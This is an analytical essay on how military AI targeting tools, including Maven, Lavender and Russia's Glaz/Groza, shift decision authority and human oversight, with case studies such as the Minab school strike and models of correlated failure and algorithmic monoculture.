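The U.S. Marine Corps used to give only particular commands access to Maven, and only on one secret network. Since October 2026, Marines in any command and at any level have been able to get an account, as Terrill reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). The Marines have also replaced their manual process for situation reports with a Maven application.

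Control of the platform itself has become more centralized. The Pentagon's AI office used to share responsibility for it with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the whole system moved to the AI office. A lieutenant may see more on the system than before, even though a single Pentagon office now oversees its development.

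A user account gives a Marine information but no right to order a strike, though the power to approve strikes could still move to lower ranks. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* describes trials in which a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on with a phone or tablet. This was a transfer of target engagement authority only if "approved" means that the soldier had permission to order an attack. It may mean only that the soldier confirmed that the software had found a real tank.

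### The war with Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in 38 days. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, partly credits Maven for this. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that after three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day.

On the first day, the Americans struck an average of one target every 86 seconds. Nobody could have studied each one at that speed, but planners may have chosen and approved many of them before the war began. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, but he didn't say how senior those humans were. The pace of the strikes doesn't show whether a general or a major approved the targets.

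Burak Oktenli, in RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, contrasts the 2026 campaign with the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, when seven bombers dropped 14 bombs on two of the sites. Planners had spent several years matching bombs to targets, and the lead pilot did not decide whether to attack, which weapon to use or how many to drop. Oktenli prefers the 2025 approach because people made the important judgments without time pressure, and he argues that the 2026 campaign reduced human deliberation almost to nothing.

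Decisions in the 2025 attack were clearly centralized, and central planners could make them well because they had a few fixed targets and years to study them. The claim about 2026 is less certain. Cooper said AI cut processes from hours or days to seconds, but this could mean that officers got their information sooner and then took as long as they liked to decide. Oktenli concedes that no army can script most of its operations in advance.

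Faster targeting may also take decisions away from allies. A country that contributes forces to a coalition often keeps a "red card", its commander's right to refuse to join a strike that breaks national rules. The commander needs time to review the target, the intelligence and the legal basis before using it. If the coalition's targeting cycle doesn't allow that time, Oktenli argues, the commander can't use the red card in practice. Real authority would then pass from the national commander to whoever runs the targeting system, even though their formal rights hadn't changed.

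### Agents in the command post

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says commanders will stay in charge of every decision. The agents would still do much of the proposing, because they select which of thousands of reports reach a commander as options.

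Many people may shape what those agents do. A defense intelligence official outside the program described widespread enthusiasm for letting people build their own agents, in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. The official called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge and thought governing them all would be nearly impossible. If a captain can write the agent that screens reports for a division, some authority moves to the captain although no one delegated it.

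A pilot project in the Pacific combines local computing with central rules. Bala Selvam, a former Marine who became the chief technical officer of Special Operations Command Pacific, found that troops depended on data centers thousands of miles away. He and Amazon's cloud company planned small computing centers that would each serve a battalion, replacing larger ones meant for whole divisions. A battalion could keep using its AI tools if it lost contact with headquarters, according to Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* (2026).

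Selvam began by asking the senior leaders in the region to list everything they expected people to do, which came to about ten tasks. He then worked down the chain of command to find out which tools each task needed. At one point he hid everyone's computers, wrote their tasks on whiteboards and returned a piece of software only when someone could say what it was for. Under the resulting procedures, a commander might assign six of ten tasks to people and the other four to agents. The battalion gets its own computers, while its superiors set the rules for using them.

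### AI staffs in two exercises

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes how officers used a generative AI adviser, Scale AI's Donovan, in two exercises in July 2025.

A U.S. Army War College course for staff officers included a planning game about the Pacific. The software, Donovan, ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Because of earlier experiments, the organizers discouraged one team from using AI at the start. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution. It produced a plausible plan that ignored limits on resources. About 30 minutes into the game, the players realized the plan was flawed, but one of them still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The delay nearly made them lose the game.

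The team lost some of its real authority because it let the software make the first proposal and then found that proposal hard to abandon, not because anyone above the team had taken a decision away from it. A better model might have detected the shortage of resources, but a plan with no obvious flaws would have been even harder to abandon. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that staffs think a problem through before they consult the AI, and that they practice with models until they have seen the models fail.

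In the other exercise, new Army strategists drafted an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the software's first one, so they had not simply followed it. But neither they nor the software brought up Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI, by its design, can't raise a consideration that nothing in the scenario suggests. One omission by one older model can't establish that, especially when the human strategists missed the same thing.

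Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They report no results from a comparable team without the software, and they didn't record whether the officers referred more or fewer questions to their superiors. The exercises are therefore better evidence that the first draft influences a staff than that AI moves decisions up or down the hierarchy.

### Russia's single system and its substitutes

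Russia spent about two decades trying to build one automated system that would link sensors, commanders and weapons from the top of its armed forces to the front. Kateryna Bondar reports in CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* that the defense ministry wrote detailed technical standards and adopted a Russian operating system but never got a complete system to the front.

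Bondar mainly blames the organizations involved. The state research institutes were good at building missiles but bad at software. They collected requirements on paper questionnaires, and several bodies shared responsibility for the data, with no clear owner. A version for tactical units reportedly took part in an exercise in 2016 and reached production by 2018, but it had unreliable data links and little resistance to jamming.

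Russian units at the front found their own tools. They marked targets on AlpineQuest, a map application for hikers, and used Discord, a chat service for gamers, to share drone video and coordinate attacks. Russian authorities banned Discord in 2024, which disrupted these improvised networks, but many units evaded the ban because they had nothing comparable to replace it. The authorities had reason to worry about foreign software, since a version of AlpineQuest with hidden spyware was circulating among soldiers by early 2025.

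The most successful replacement is Glaz/Groza, from an unknown developer. Glaz runs on the drone operator's controller. When the operator puts the crosshair on a target and clicks, Glaz works out the coordinates and sends them to a colleague's tablet running Groza. Groza calculates how to aim the guns, and a fire direction officer sends the mission to the guns. When the first shell lands, the operator marks the impact and Groza corrects the aim. Crews used to do this with manual calculations and voice reports. Bondar writes that the software has cut the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes.

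In this workflow, the people who find the target and those who fire at it can work together without a higher headquarters. Their orders determine whether they are allowed to, but Bondar doesn't cover those orders. The software has clearly moved information and calculation to the front, but the evidence that it moved approval of strikes there is weaker.

The ministry is still pursuing a common system. In August 2025 Defense Minister Andrei Belousov announced Svod, which is meant to give tactical units a shared picture of the battlefield. He planned trials that fall and later a rollout to all operational units. It is unclear whether Svod is new or a revival of the failed tactical system. Groza has also gained functions for reserving radio frequencies, planning drone routes and tracking drone stocks. These help Russians avoid accidentally jamming drones, but they also give whoever coordinates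 the frequencies some say over who flies.

Belousov also ordered a central database of losses inflicted by drones. A ministry video showed software that links each pilot's footage to a personal number, so that instructors can track the pilot's progress and nobody can make up hits. The video was probably partly propaganda. If the database works as shown, it could reduce front-line units' real authority, because superiors would no longer depend on what subordinates choose to report.

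### Why Russian officers stayed rigid

False reports are a serious problem in the Russian army, according to Fabrizio Minniti and Giangiuseppe Pili in RUSI's *Russia’s Selective Adaptation*. They argue that the army adapts its tactics and technology quickly but its way of commanding very slowly. The Kremlin sees initiative at lower levels as a political threat, so the army rewards officers for compliance and punishes them for acting without permission, and subordinates learn to report what their superiors want to hear.

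The army also lacks professional sergeants with the training and authority to lead, a shortage that better software doesn't fix. The most junior professionally trained leader is a lieutenant, who also has to do a sergeant's job. Decisions therefore move up the chain of command, and senior officers have moved closer to the front to keep control, which has contributed to heavy losses among them.

Minniti and Pili mostly discuss different decisions from Bondar, so their accounts conflict less than they first appear to. A drone crew and an artillery officer may decide which truck to hit, while a general still decides where and when the brigade attacks. Russian forces can now find and strike distant targets faster than their commanders can set priorities and coordinate different kinds of force. Neither account compares units that have Glaz/Groza with units that don't, so neither can show how much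 the software changed.

The uneven progress of Russian AI may be another reason. Russian specialists rate their military software for recognizing images and signals as close to ready or in use, but their software for analyzing text as experimental. Text software would help a general's staff, because commanders spend more than 55 percent of their planning time drafting, presenting and approving documents, but the tools that help drone crews arrived first. This advantage for the front may not last, because Russian developers are already adapting language models from abroad.

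### Ukraine's drone units and its generals

Ukraine's army also has Soviet origins, but volunteers, companies and individual brigades have done much of its work on drones and software. In early 2025, Russian military scholars judged their forces to be 1.5 to 2 years behind systems like Delta, which combines a shared battlefield picture with tools for controlling drones.

Matei and Reed illustrate the division of work with a scene near Bakhmut. A brigade intelligence officer looks at a screen showing enemy positions, each with a threat level and a confidence score. Software called Vezha and Avengers has already gone through the day's drone video and tagged thousands of targets, giving the officer analysis that would once have taken a large staff. Analysts at higher headquarters use the same software to look for broader patterns in what many brigades are facing.

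Ukraine also influences drone units without ordering them to hit particular targets. Under a scheme introduced in 2024, units earn points for strikes they can prove on video and exchange the points for drones and other equipment. The government decides how many points each kind of target is worth. A drone commander may ignore these values, but will then receive less equipment. The points work somewhat like the prices that Hayek thought could coordinate people without a central plan, except that the government sets their values.

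Complaints about the army's top command describe much more direct control. General Oleksandr Syrskyi, who trained at a Soviet officer school in Moscow, became commander-in-chief in February 2024. In 2025 Bohdan Krotevych, a former chief of staff of the Azov brigade, accused him of micromanaging the army and called for him to go. That May, Oleksandr Shyrshyn, a battalion commander in the 47th Mechanized Brigade, asked to leave his post and publicly complained that his superiors were giving him senseless tasks.

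Critics often attribute this style to Soviet habits, but a shortage of soldiers could also produce some of the same behavior, because someone has to decide which of two threatened towns gets the only spare battalion. The shortage is a much weaker explanation for orders about how the battalion should fight once it arrives. A shared picture of the battlefield like Delta's makes both kinds of order easier to give, but neither officer was complaining mainly about software.

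The view that institutions matter more than technology fits the larger decisions fairly well, since Russian generals kept control of operations even as their drone crews became faster. It fits the smaller decisions less well, because the Russian army, which distrusts initiative, and the American army, which officially encourages it, both gave people far from headquarters better ways to find targets.

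The price and supply of weapons may affect who decides to fire them more than software or an army's command tradition does. A small attack drone costs a few hundred dollars, so a crew that wastes one on a poor target loses little, and a general has no reason to approve each flight. A Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $2 million, and the United States has a limited supply. An American commander would have good reason to control who fires one, even if army doctrine favored delegation and the captain had excellent software.

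## Where human oversight of AI decisions sits

A general who approves every Tomahawk launch still relies on other people to identify the buildings on the target list. If a file mislabels a school as a barracks, the general may approve the strike after careful thought and still hit the school.

On this view, AI moves authority to the people who configure the system, rather than up to generals or down to captains. These people choose its data, its thresholds (such as the score at which someone counts as a suspect) and its defaults (what happens if nobody steps in). They may be programmers, company staff or analysts at another agency, and many never see an individual case.

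### From caseworkers to system designers

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis (2002) made this argument in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* about the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Caseworkers had once read each file and used their own judgment. Later, software guided them through each case and left less room for exceptions. Eventually the computer handled nearly everything. For example, a camera photographs a speeding car, a database supplies the owner's address, and a fine goes out without any official considering the case.

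Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion, the freedom to choose within the rules, had passed to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turned the law into software. If a law gives grants to students whose parents have low incomes, for example, a designer has to decide whether a one-time payment to a parent who has lost a job counts as income. A caseworker might have ignored the payment for a family in trouble, but the designer's choice, which may look like a technical detail, settles thousands of applications at once.

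Caseworkers have favorites and bad days, while software at least treats similar cases the same way. But the Dutch agencies applied detailed laws to huge numbers of similar cases, and applicants could appeal, which people on a target list can't do.

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe a similar shift in military AI. They sort systems into five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, software gathers data and makes recommendations, and a person decides. At the second, it ranks the options, which begins to shape people's views before they deliberate. By the fourth, people exercise authority mainly by designing and authorizing the system in advance. They still count this as meaningful human involvement, and think the danger comes more from people disengaging than from autonomy itself. They don't test their classification on real units.

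Some of these designers are vendors whose customers can't overrule them. Park describes three levels of control over a commercial language model. The vendor trains it, the organization that buys it writes its instructions and workflow, and the user asks it questions. The organization and the user can adjust the model's behavior only within the limits set by the vendor's training. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after this training in scenarios with two options. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances justified a change.

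Park also calculates how hard a recommendation is to reverse. If a model chooses one option with probability p under neutral wording, getting it to favor the other means shifting its behavior by at least

½ ln[1/(4p(1 − p))],

on a standard scale of the distance between probabilities. The distance is 0.51 if p is 90 percent and 1.61 if p is 99 percent. The second model is therefore about three times as hard to reverse, although a user who asks each model a single question would probably get the same answer from both. An army that trains its own model, or can retrain the one it buys, keeps more of this control.

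### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person left in charge of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but the automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at that altitude and then handed over control when flying was hardest.

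Elish's argument suggests testing human oversight by asking whether the person who will take the blame had the time, information and permission to decide differently. Under mission command, superiors remain accountable for decisions they delegate, so they too can be blamed for something they didn't decide. But they chose to delegate, whereas Elish's operators didn't choose how the automation would work.

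### Where the rules place the human

The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in January 2023. The directive required weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It set no minimum time for a decision or rank for the person making it. The Congressional Research Service reads the phrase as requiring human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. The directive also required senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

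The directive therefore lets people exercise much of their judgment in advance. It covers weapons, though, and a program that lists targets for people to approve isn't a weapon. An army that uses such a program already has a human making the final decision, which is what many critics of autonomous weapons ask for. But witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

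Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Another article requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

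The Act thus has a person oversee the system where it is used, but puts much of the duty on the designer. It also protects the right to override, although Hoffman and colleagues found that recruiters who more often overrode a hiring test chose people who left sooner. One defense of the Act is that it aims to protect applicants' rights as well as the quality of hiring. A recruiter who chooses worse than the test on average may still be the only person who notices that it has misread a disabled applicant's answers.

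The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. For civilian systems, the timetable has been in dispute. The Act as passed in 2024 applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest for most of them and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

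### Lavender and the 20-second check

In *+972 Magazine*, Yuval Abraham (2024) drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza to describe an Israeli system called Lavender. According to the officers, Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at one stage it marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspects. Early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying data.

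One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target and described having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* notes reports that the human decision amounted to confirming that the person was male. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be an error, but a man listed by mistake would pass the check.

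Other people had made the larger choices of which known militants Lavender would learn from and what score put a person on the list. Officers told Abraham that the threshold changed during the war. To see how much this can matter, suppose software scores a million people, 30,000 of whom are fighters.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters listed | 18,000 | 27,000 |
| Others listed by mistake | 1,940 | 9,700 |
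| Share of the list that is wrong | About 10% | About 26% |

Lowering the threshold adds 9,000 fighters and almost 8,000 people who aren't fighters. The analyst's job looks the same in both cases.

Commanders above the analysts also set the limits on civilian deaths. Two officers told Abraham that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed strikes on junior militants that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. It several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander. A *New York Times* investigation in December 2024 reported that an order at the start of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilians. The order moved approval down the hierarchy, but the limit was set at the top, and analysts who thought it too high could not change it.

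The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said analysts must independently examine each target to check that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own rules. It denied carrying out strikes when the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the military advantage. It later told the *Times* that its rules of engagement had changed after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, but that its forces had followed the law.

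The six officers were anonymous, and outsiders can't check the orders they described. But the two accounts of human review conflict less than they seem to, because the military described what analysts have to do, while the officers described how long they spent doing it.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including about 120 children. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The New York Times (2026) reported that it had been fenced off from the base since sometime between 2013 and 2016, and that satellite images showed a sports field and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still passed the building to U.S. Central Command with a code marking it as military.

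An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, according to Torpey (2026) in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, an article based on Bloomberg's reporting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a *Los Angeles Times* report that investigators saw the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures.

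Human approval also failed to prevent the Minab school strike. Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date, and approved strikes that included this one. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

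The officials who spoke to Bloomberg also blamed overreliance on the Maven Smart System. Staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected the software to flag old records and contradictions, though Torpey notes that it isn't clear why they expected this. The target-development platform may have displayed the warnings while Maven did not, but the reports don't show whether this happened.

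According to Torpey, Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its product was to blame. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, flags inconsistencies, and has reportedly caught some. The company could therefore have offered such a check earlier. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Larry Lewis, who has advised the U.S. government on civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

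Others blame people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that AI at the time mostly helped with unknown or moving targets, while the base at Minab was a fixed site the military already knew about. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, but that doesn't show how much the human relied on the software.

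Control was spread over several organizations and many years. Intelligence staff decided what the building was, software recommended it and commanders approved it. The wrong label supports the view that power lies with whoever chooses the data. The bypassed warnings are evidence against that view, because senior officers overrode a built-in safeguard. If CNN's sources are right, those officers had real as well as formal authority, so they don't fit Elish's description of people who take the blame without having control. Blaming the software would understate their responsibility.

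As of November 26, the Pentagon had not released its report on the attack, O'Connor writes. Central Command's Admiral Cooper told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It found that the U.S. had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond mere negligence". American officials didn't respond to the mission's requests.

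### How long each target gets

The pace on the war's first day was one target every 86 seconds, which is how long each review could last if one person checked every target that day. Reviews could last longer if several people worked at once or started before the war. The table shows how long reviewers could spend on each of 1,000 targets if they did nothing else.

| Who reviews | Time per target |
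|---|---|
| One commander, for 24 hours without a break | 86 seconds |
| 20 reviewers, for 12 hours each | 14 minutes |
| The same 20, with two people checking each target separately | 7 minutes each |
| The same 20, working 12 hours a day for 30 days | 7 hours |

Fourteen minutes is probably enough to compare a label with a recent satellite image. The school in Minab had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, so a reviewer who searched for it could have found the mistake in a minute or two. But fourteen minutes isn't enough to ask another agency why its images are old and get an answer.

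The military had known about the base for years, so staff could have asked long before February. But according to Bloomberg's sources, the demand for so many strikes on the first day cut the time for extra confirmation. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small".

The same arithmetic gives a different result for Lavender. At 20 seconds per name, one analyst working 12-hour days could check 37,000 names in about 17 days. At 14.4 minutes per name, 20 analysts would need 37 days, which is slow for an army at war but possible. If the officers' account is accurate, the 20-second check reflected a choice about how many analysts to assign and how long to wait.

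### What approving each case can catch

A person who approves individual cases can notice things that no rule mentions. One commander refused to bomb a mosque full of weapons, partly because allied forces were due the next day. In Minab, a reviewer who looked at a recent image might have asked why a naval base had a painted playground.

A reviewer mostly sees what is in the file. The analyst's note from 2019 never reached the people who planned the strike. A second reviewer with the same file may well make the same mistake. Reviewers also can't correct omissions, because they never see a target that the software wrongly leaves off the list.

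The best argument for case approval is that it can stop a particular missile for a reason nobody foresaw. People may also be better at identifying objects. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 report in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in bad conditions such as poor weather, compared with 84 percent overall for human analysts. Those figures are old for AI, and the gap may have closed since, but the argument about unforeseen reasons would still hold.

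### What rules can catch

A rule can prevent a class of errors before anyone reviews a case. The military's no-strike list, for example, names schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not attack. In ProPublica's *The US Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, former officials said that under a Pentagon program to reduce civilian harm, staff would have started mapping civilian life in Iran and updating this list months before the war.

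The Trump administration had cut the program's staff by about 90 percent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although the command refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. According to Torpey, nobody from the program reviewed the site in Minab before the launch. The former officials have an interest in defending work they or their colleagues lost. Critics of the program said the laws of war and existing procedures already protected civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate. It was unclear in March whether the school was on the no-strike list.

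A rule can also focus reviewers' time on the cases that need it. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 targets rest on old intelligence, and the software won't let anyone approve those without a full review. If the 20 reviewers spend 5 minutes on each of the other 900, they have 99 minutes for each of the 100. Commanders in a hurry might resent this rule, and if the officer demanding more targets can switch it off, it is only a warning.

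An error in a rule affects every case the rule covers. If an entry on a no-strike list is outdated, the list is wrong each time someone relies on that entry. Rules can also authorize harm, as the reported limit of 20 civilian deaths per junior militant did. An analyst who follows such a limit is complying with human oversight, because a human set it.

The best argument for oversight by rules is that rule-writers can take weeks, consult lawyers and look at many cases together. They also have to state their choices, which lets others dispute them. If a general writes down that 90 percent confidence is enough, a lawyer or legislator with access to the rule can object to the number. People who approve a thousand decisions separately may make the same choice without ever stating it. CSET also recommends rules for users, including exams for people who operate decision support in lethal operations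 and regular certification of their units.

### What an audit can catch

A later audit can find patterns that aren't visible in any single case. If 10 of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong building, investigators who examine 50 strikes at random have about a 40 percent chance of picking at least one of those 10, and about a 97 percent chance if they examine 300. They also have to find out what was in each building, which may be impossible without people on the ground.

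An audit can't help people who have already been killed, and it can prevent further errors only if someone acts on the result. Abraham reported that Israeli intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found that about 90 percent were correct. Commanders accepted the error rate of about 10 percent, and the army approved Lavender for wide use. If the same rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong.

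Lewis gives the best argument for audits. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can make such errors faster. He told Newsweek that whether anyone checks a decision afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine makes it. Audits can also change what units do next. According to notes that ProPublica reviewed, Admiral Bradley, who later ordered the second strike on the alleged smuggling boat, ordered reviews of errant strikes and used the findings to require changes.

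Human oversight depends heavily on who controls the audit. American forces normally assess an important strike in three stages. According to Cohen, they finished the first two within a week of the attack on the school. But as of early July nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all the relevant evidence. An official told CNN that a separate investigation was meant to replace that stage. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a report in April.

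Central Command then kept the report. The official said it needed more work because the failures went back years. CNN's sources said the command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have used it to avoid another mistake.

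## Does centralization make failures more correlated?

The outdated label on the school in Minab led to one disastrous attack, but an error in something that a hundred units share, such as a threshold, a model or a satellite link, can lead to a hundred bad decisions on the same day. An organization that makes fewer mistakes than before can therefore still be in more danger if those mistakes now happen at the same time.

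### The same average, a worse worst case

Take an army with n units, each of which makes a serious mistake in a given operation with probability p. On average, np units fail. How far the total strays from that average depends on the correlation ρ between any two units' failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Each unit contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total, and each of the n(n − 1) ways to pair one unit with another contributes ρp(1 − p). The variance is therefore

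np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, gives the typical distance from the average. The table compares 100 units, each of which fails 5 percent of the time, with a central system that decides for all 100 at once and is wrong 2 percent of the time.

| | Average failures | Standard deviation | Chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units fail independently (ρ = 0) | 5 | 2.2 | Practically zero |
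| Some correlation (ρ = 0.3) | 5 | 12.1 | 1.5% |
| Units always fail together (ρ = 1) | 5 | 21.8 | 5% |
| One central system | 2 | 14.0 | 2% |

If units fail independently, 15 or more fail in only about one operation in 7,000. The 1.5 percent in the second row assumes that all the units follow one shared report in 30 percent of operations and use their own judgment in the rest. On that assumption, an army whose units mostly use their own judgment runs nearly the same risk of total failure as the central system and makes more mistakes on average. If the same correlation had other causes, the 1.5 percent figure would be different.

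Which system is better depends on how the losses add up. A tax office that sends out 100 wrong bills does roughly 100 times the harm of sending out one, so it should prefer the central system, which averages two errors instead of five. An army that can rescue ten failed units with its reserves, but loses the campaign if all 100 fail, should worry more about the chance of total failure, shown in the last column. Over 50 operations, the central system has about a 64 percent chance of at least one total failure.

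### When the second signature adds nothing

Organizations often have a second person check a decision to catch mistakes. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways to use two reviewers. In a hierarchy, a proposal goes ahead only if both reviewers accept it. In a "polyarchy", it goes ahead if either accepts it, much as an inventor rejected by one company can try another.

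In an invented example, each reviewer accepts 20 percent of bad proposals and 80 percent of good ones.

| | Bad proposals accepted | Good proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 80% |
| Two independent reviewers, both must accept | 4% | 64% |
| Two independent reviewers, either may accept | 36% | 96% |
| Two reviewers who follow the same recommendation | 20% | 80% |

The hierarchy rejects more bad proposals than the polyarchy, but also more good ones, so the choice depends on whether approving a bad proposal or rejecting a good one does more harm. An army might want two officers to agree before a strike near a hospital, but let either of two sentries raise the alarm.

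Both arrangements depend on the reviewers making independent mistakes. If both reviewers follow the same recommendation, they always agree, and the organization's error rate is back to 20 percent. If their errors are partly correlated, two reviewers who must agree let through a share p² + ρp(1 − p) of bad proposals, which is 12 percent when p is 0.2 and the correlation ρ is 0.5.

A shared recommendation can make two reviewers worse than one. Sah and Stiglitz found that reviewers should be less strict in a hierarchy, where both must approve a proposal, than in a polyarchy, where either can, because in a hierarchy the other also checks. Suppose each relaxes enough to accept 30 percent of bad proposals. Only 9 percent get through if they judge independently, but 30 percent do if both rely on the same software and each expects the other to catch its errors. A strike that needs five approvals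 can have this problem if all five officers read the same file.

### One boss or one model

Sah and Stiglitz (1991), in *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations*, showed that central authority can correlate errors without any software. In their model, good managers are better than bad ones at choosing good managers. If a good manager picks a good one 80 percent of the time and a bad manager does so 40 percent of the time, then in the long run two-thirds of managers are good, whether ten managers each choose their own successor or one boss chooses all ten.

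All ten choices are bad about once in 59,000 times when the managers choose separately, but about once in 500 when one boss makes them all, because a bad boss tends to make ten bad choices. The chance that all ten are good also rises, from 1.7 to 7.2 percent. Centralization here leaves average quality unchanged but makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely.

A shared model can have the same effect when nobody has centralized authority at all, so it helps to keep the two apart.

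| | Varied information and models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters decides for everyone | All units are right or wrong together, but independent sources can warn headquarters of an error | All units are right or wrong together, and nobody has another source to check against |
| Each unit decides | Errors are mostly separate | Units can still fail together |

An army's organization chart and approval rules show who has the authority to decide, but not how correlated its units' failures are. Captains who all consult the same adviser may walk into the same ambush, even if each has full authority to ignore the advice. A common battlefield picture, such as the one Russia plans to give its tactical units through Svod, makes failures more correlated even if the same people still make every decision.

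### Algorithmic monoculture

When many decision makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every farmer plants the same variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without a shock that hits everyone at once.

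In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that both can buy. The firms hire in random order, so the second takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, some algorithms are accurate enough that each firm should use them whatever the other does, yet the two firms together hire worse people than if both had used their own rankings.

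A small calculation with the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings that they also use, shows how this happens. Two firms hire in turn from three candidates, one of whom is outstanding. Each firm's own ranking puts that person first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm's ranking does so 61 percent of the time. One of the firms hires the outstanding candidate 88.4 percent of the time if both use their own rankings, but 87.8 percent of the time if both use the algorithm. When the algorithm fails to rank the best candidate first, the second firm relies on the same mistaken ranking, whereas a separate ranking might have put that candidate ahead.

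The loss in this example is tiny. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) say the same of the original model, which Raghavan helped develop. They also cite a result that if firms can choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the total quality of the people hired is at least half of the best possible. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

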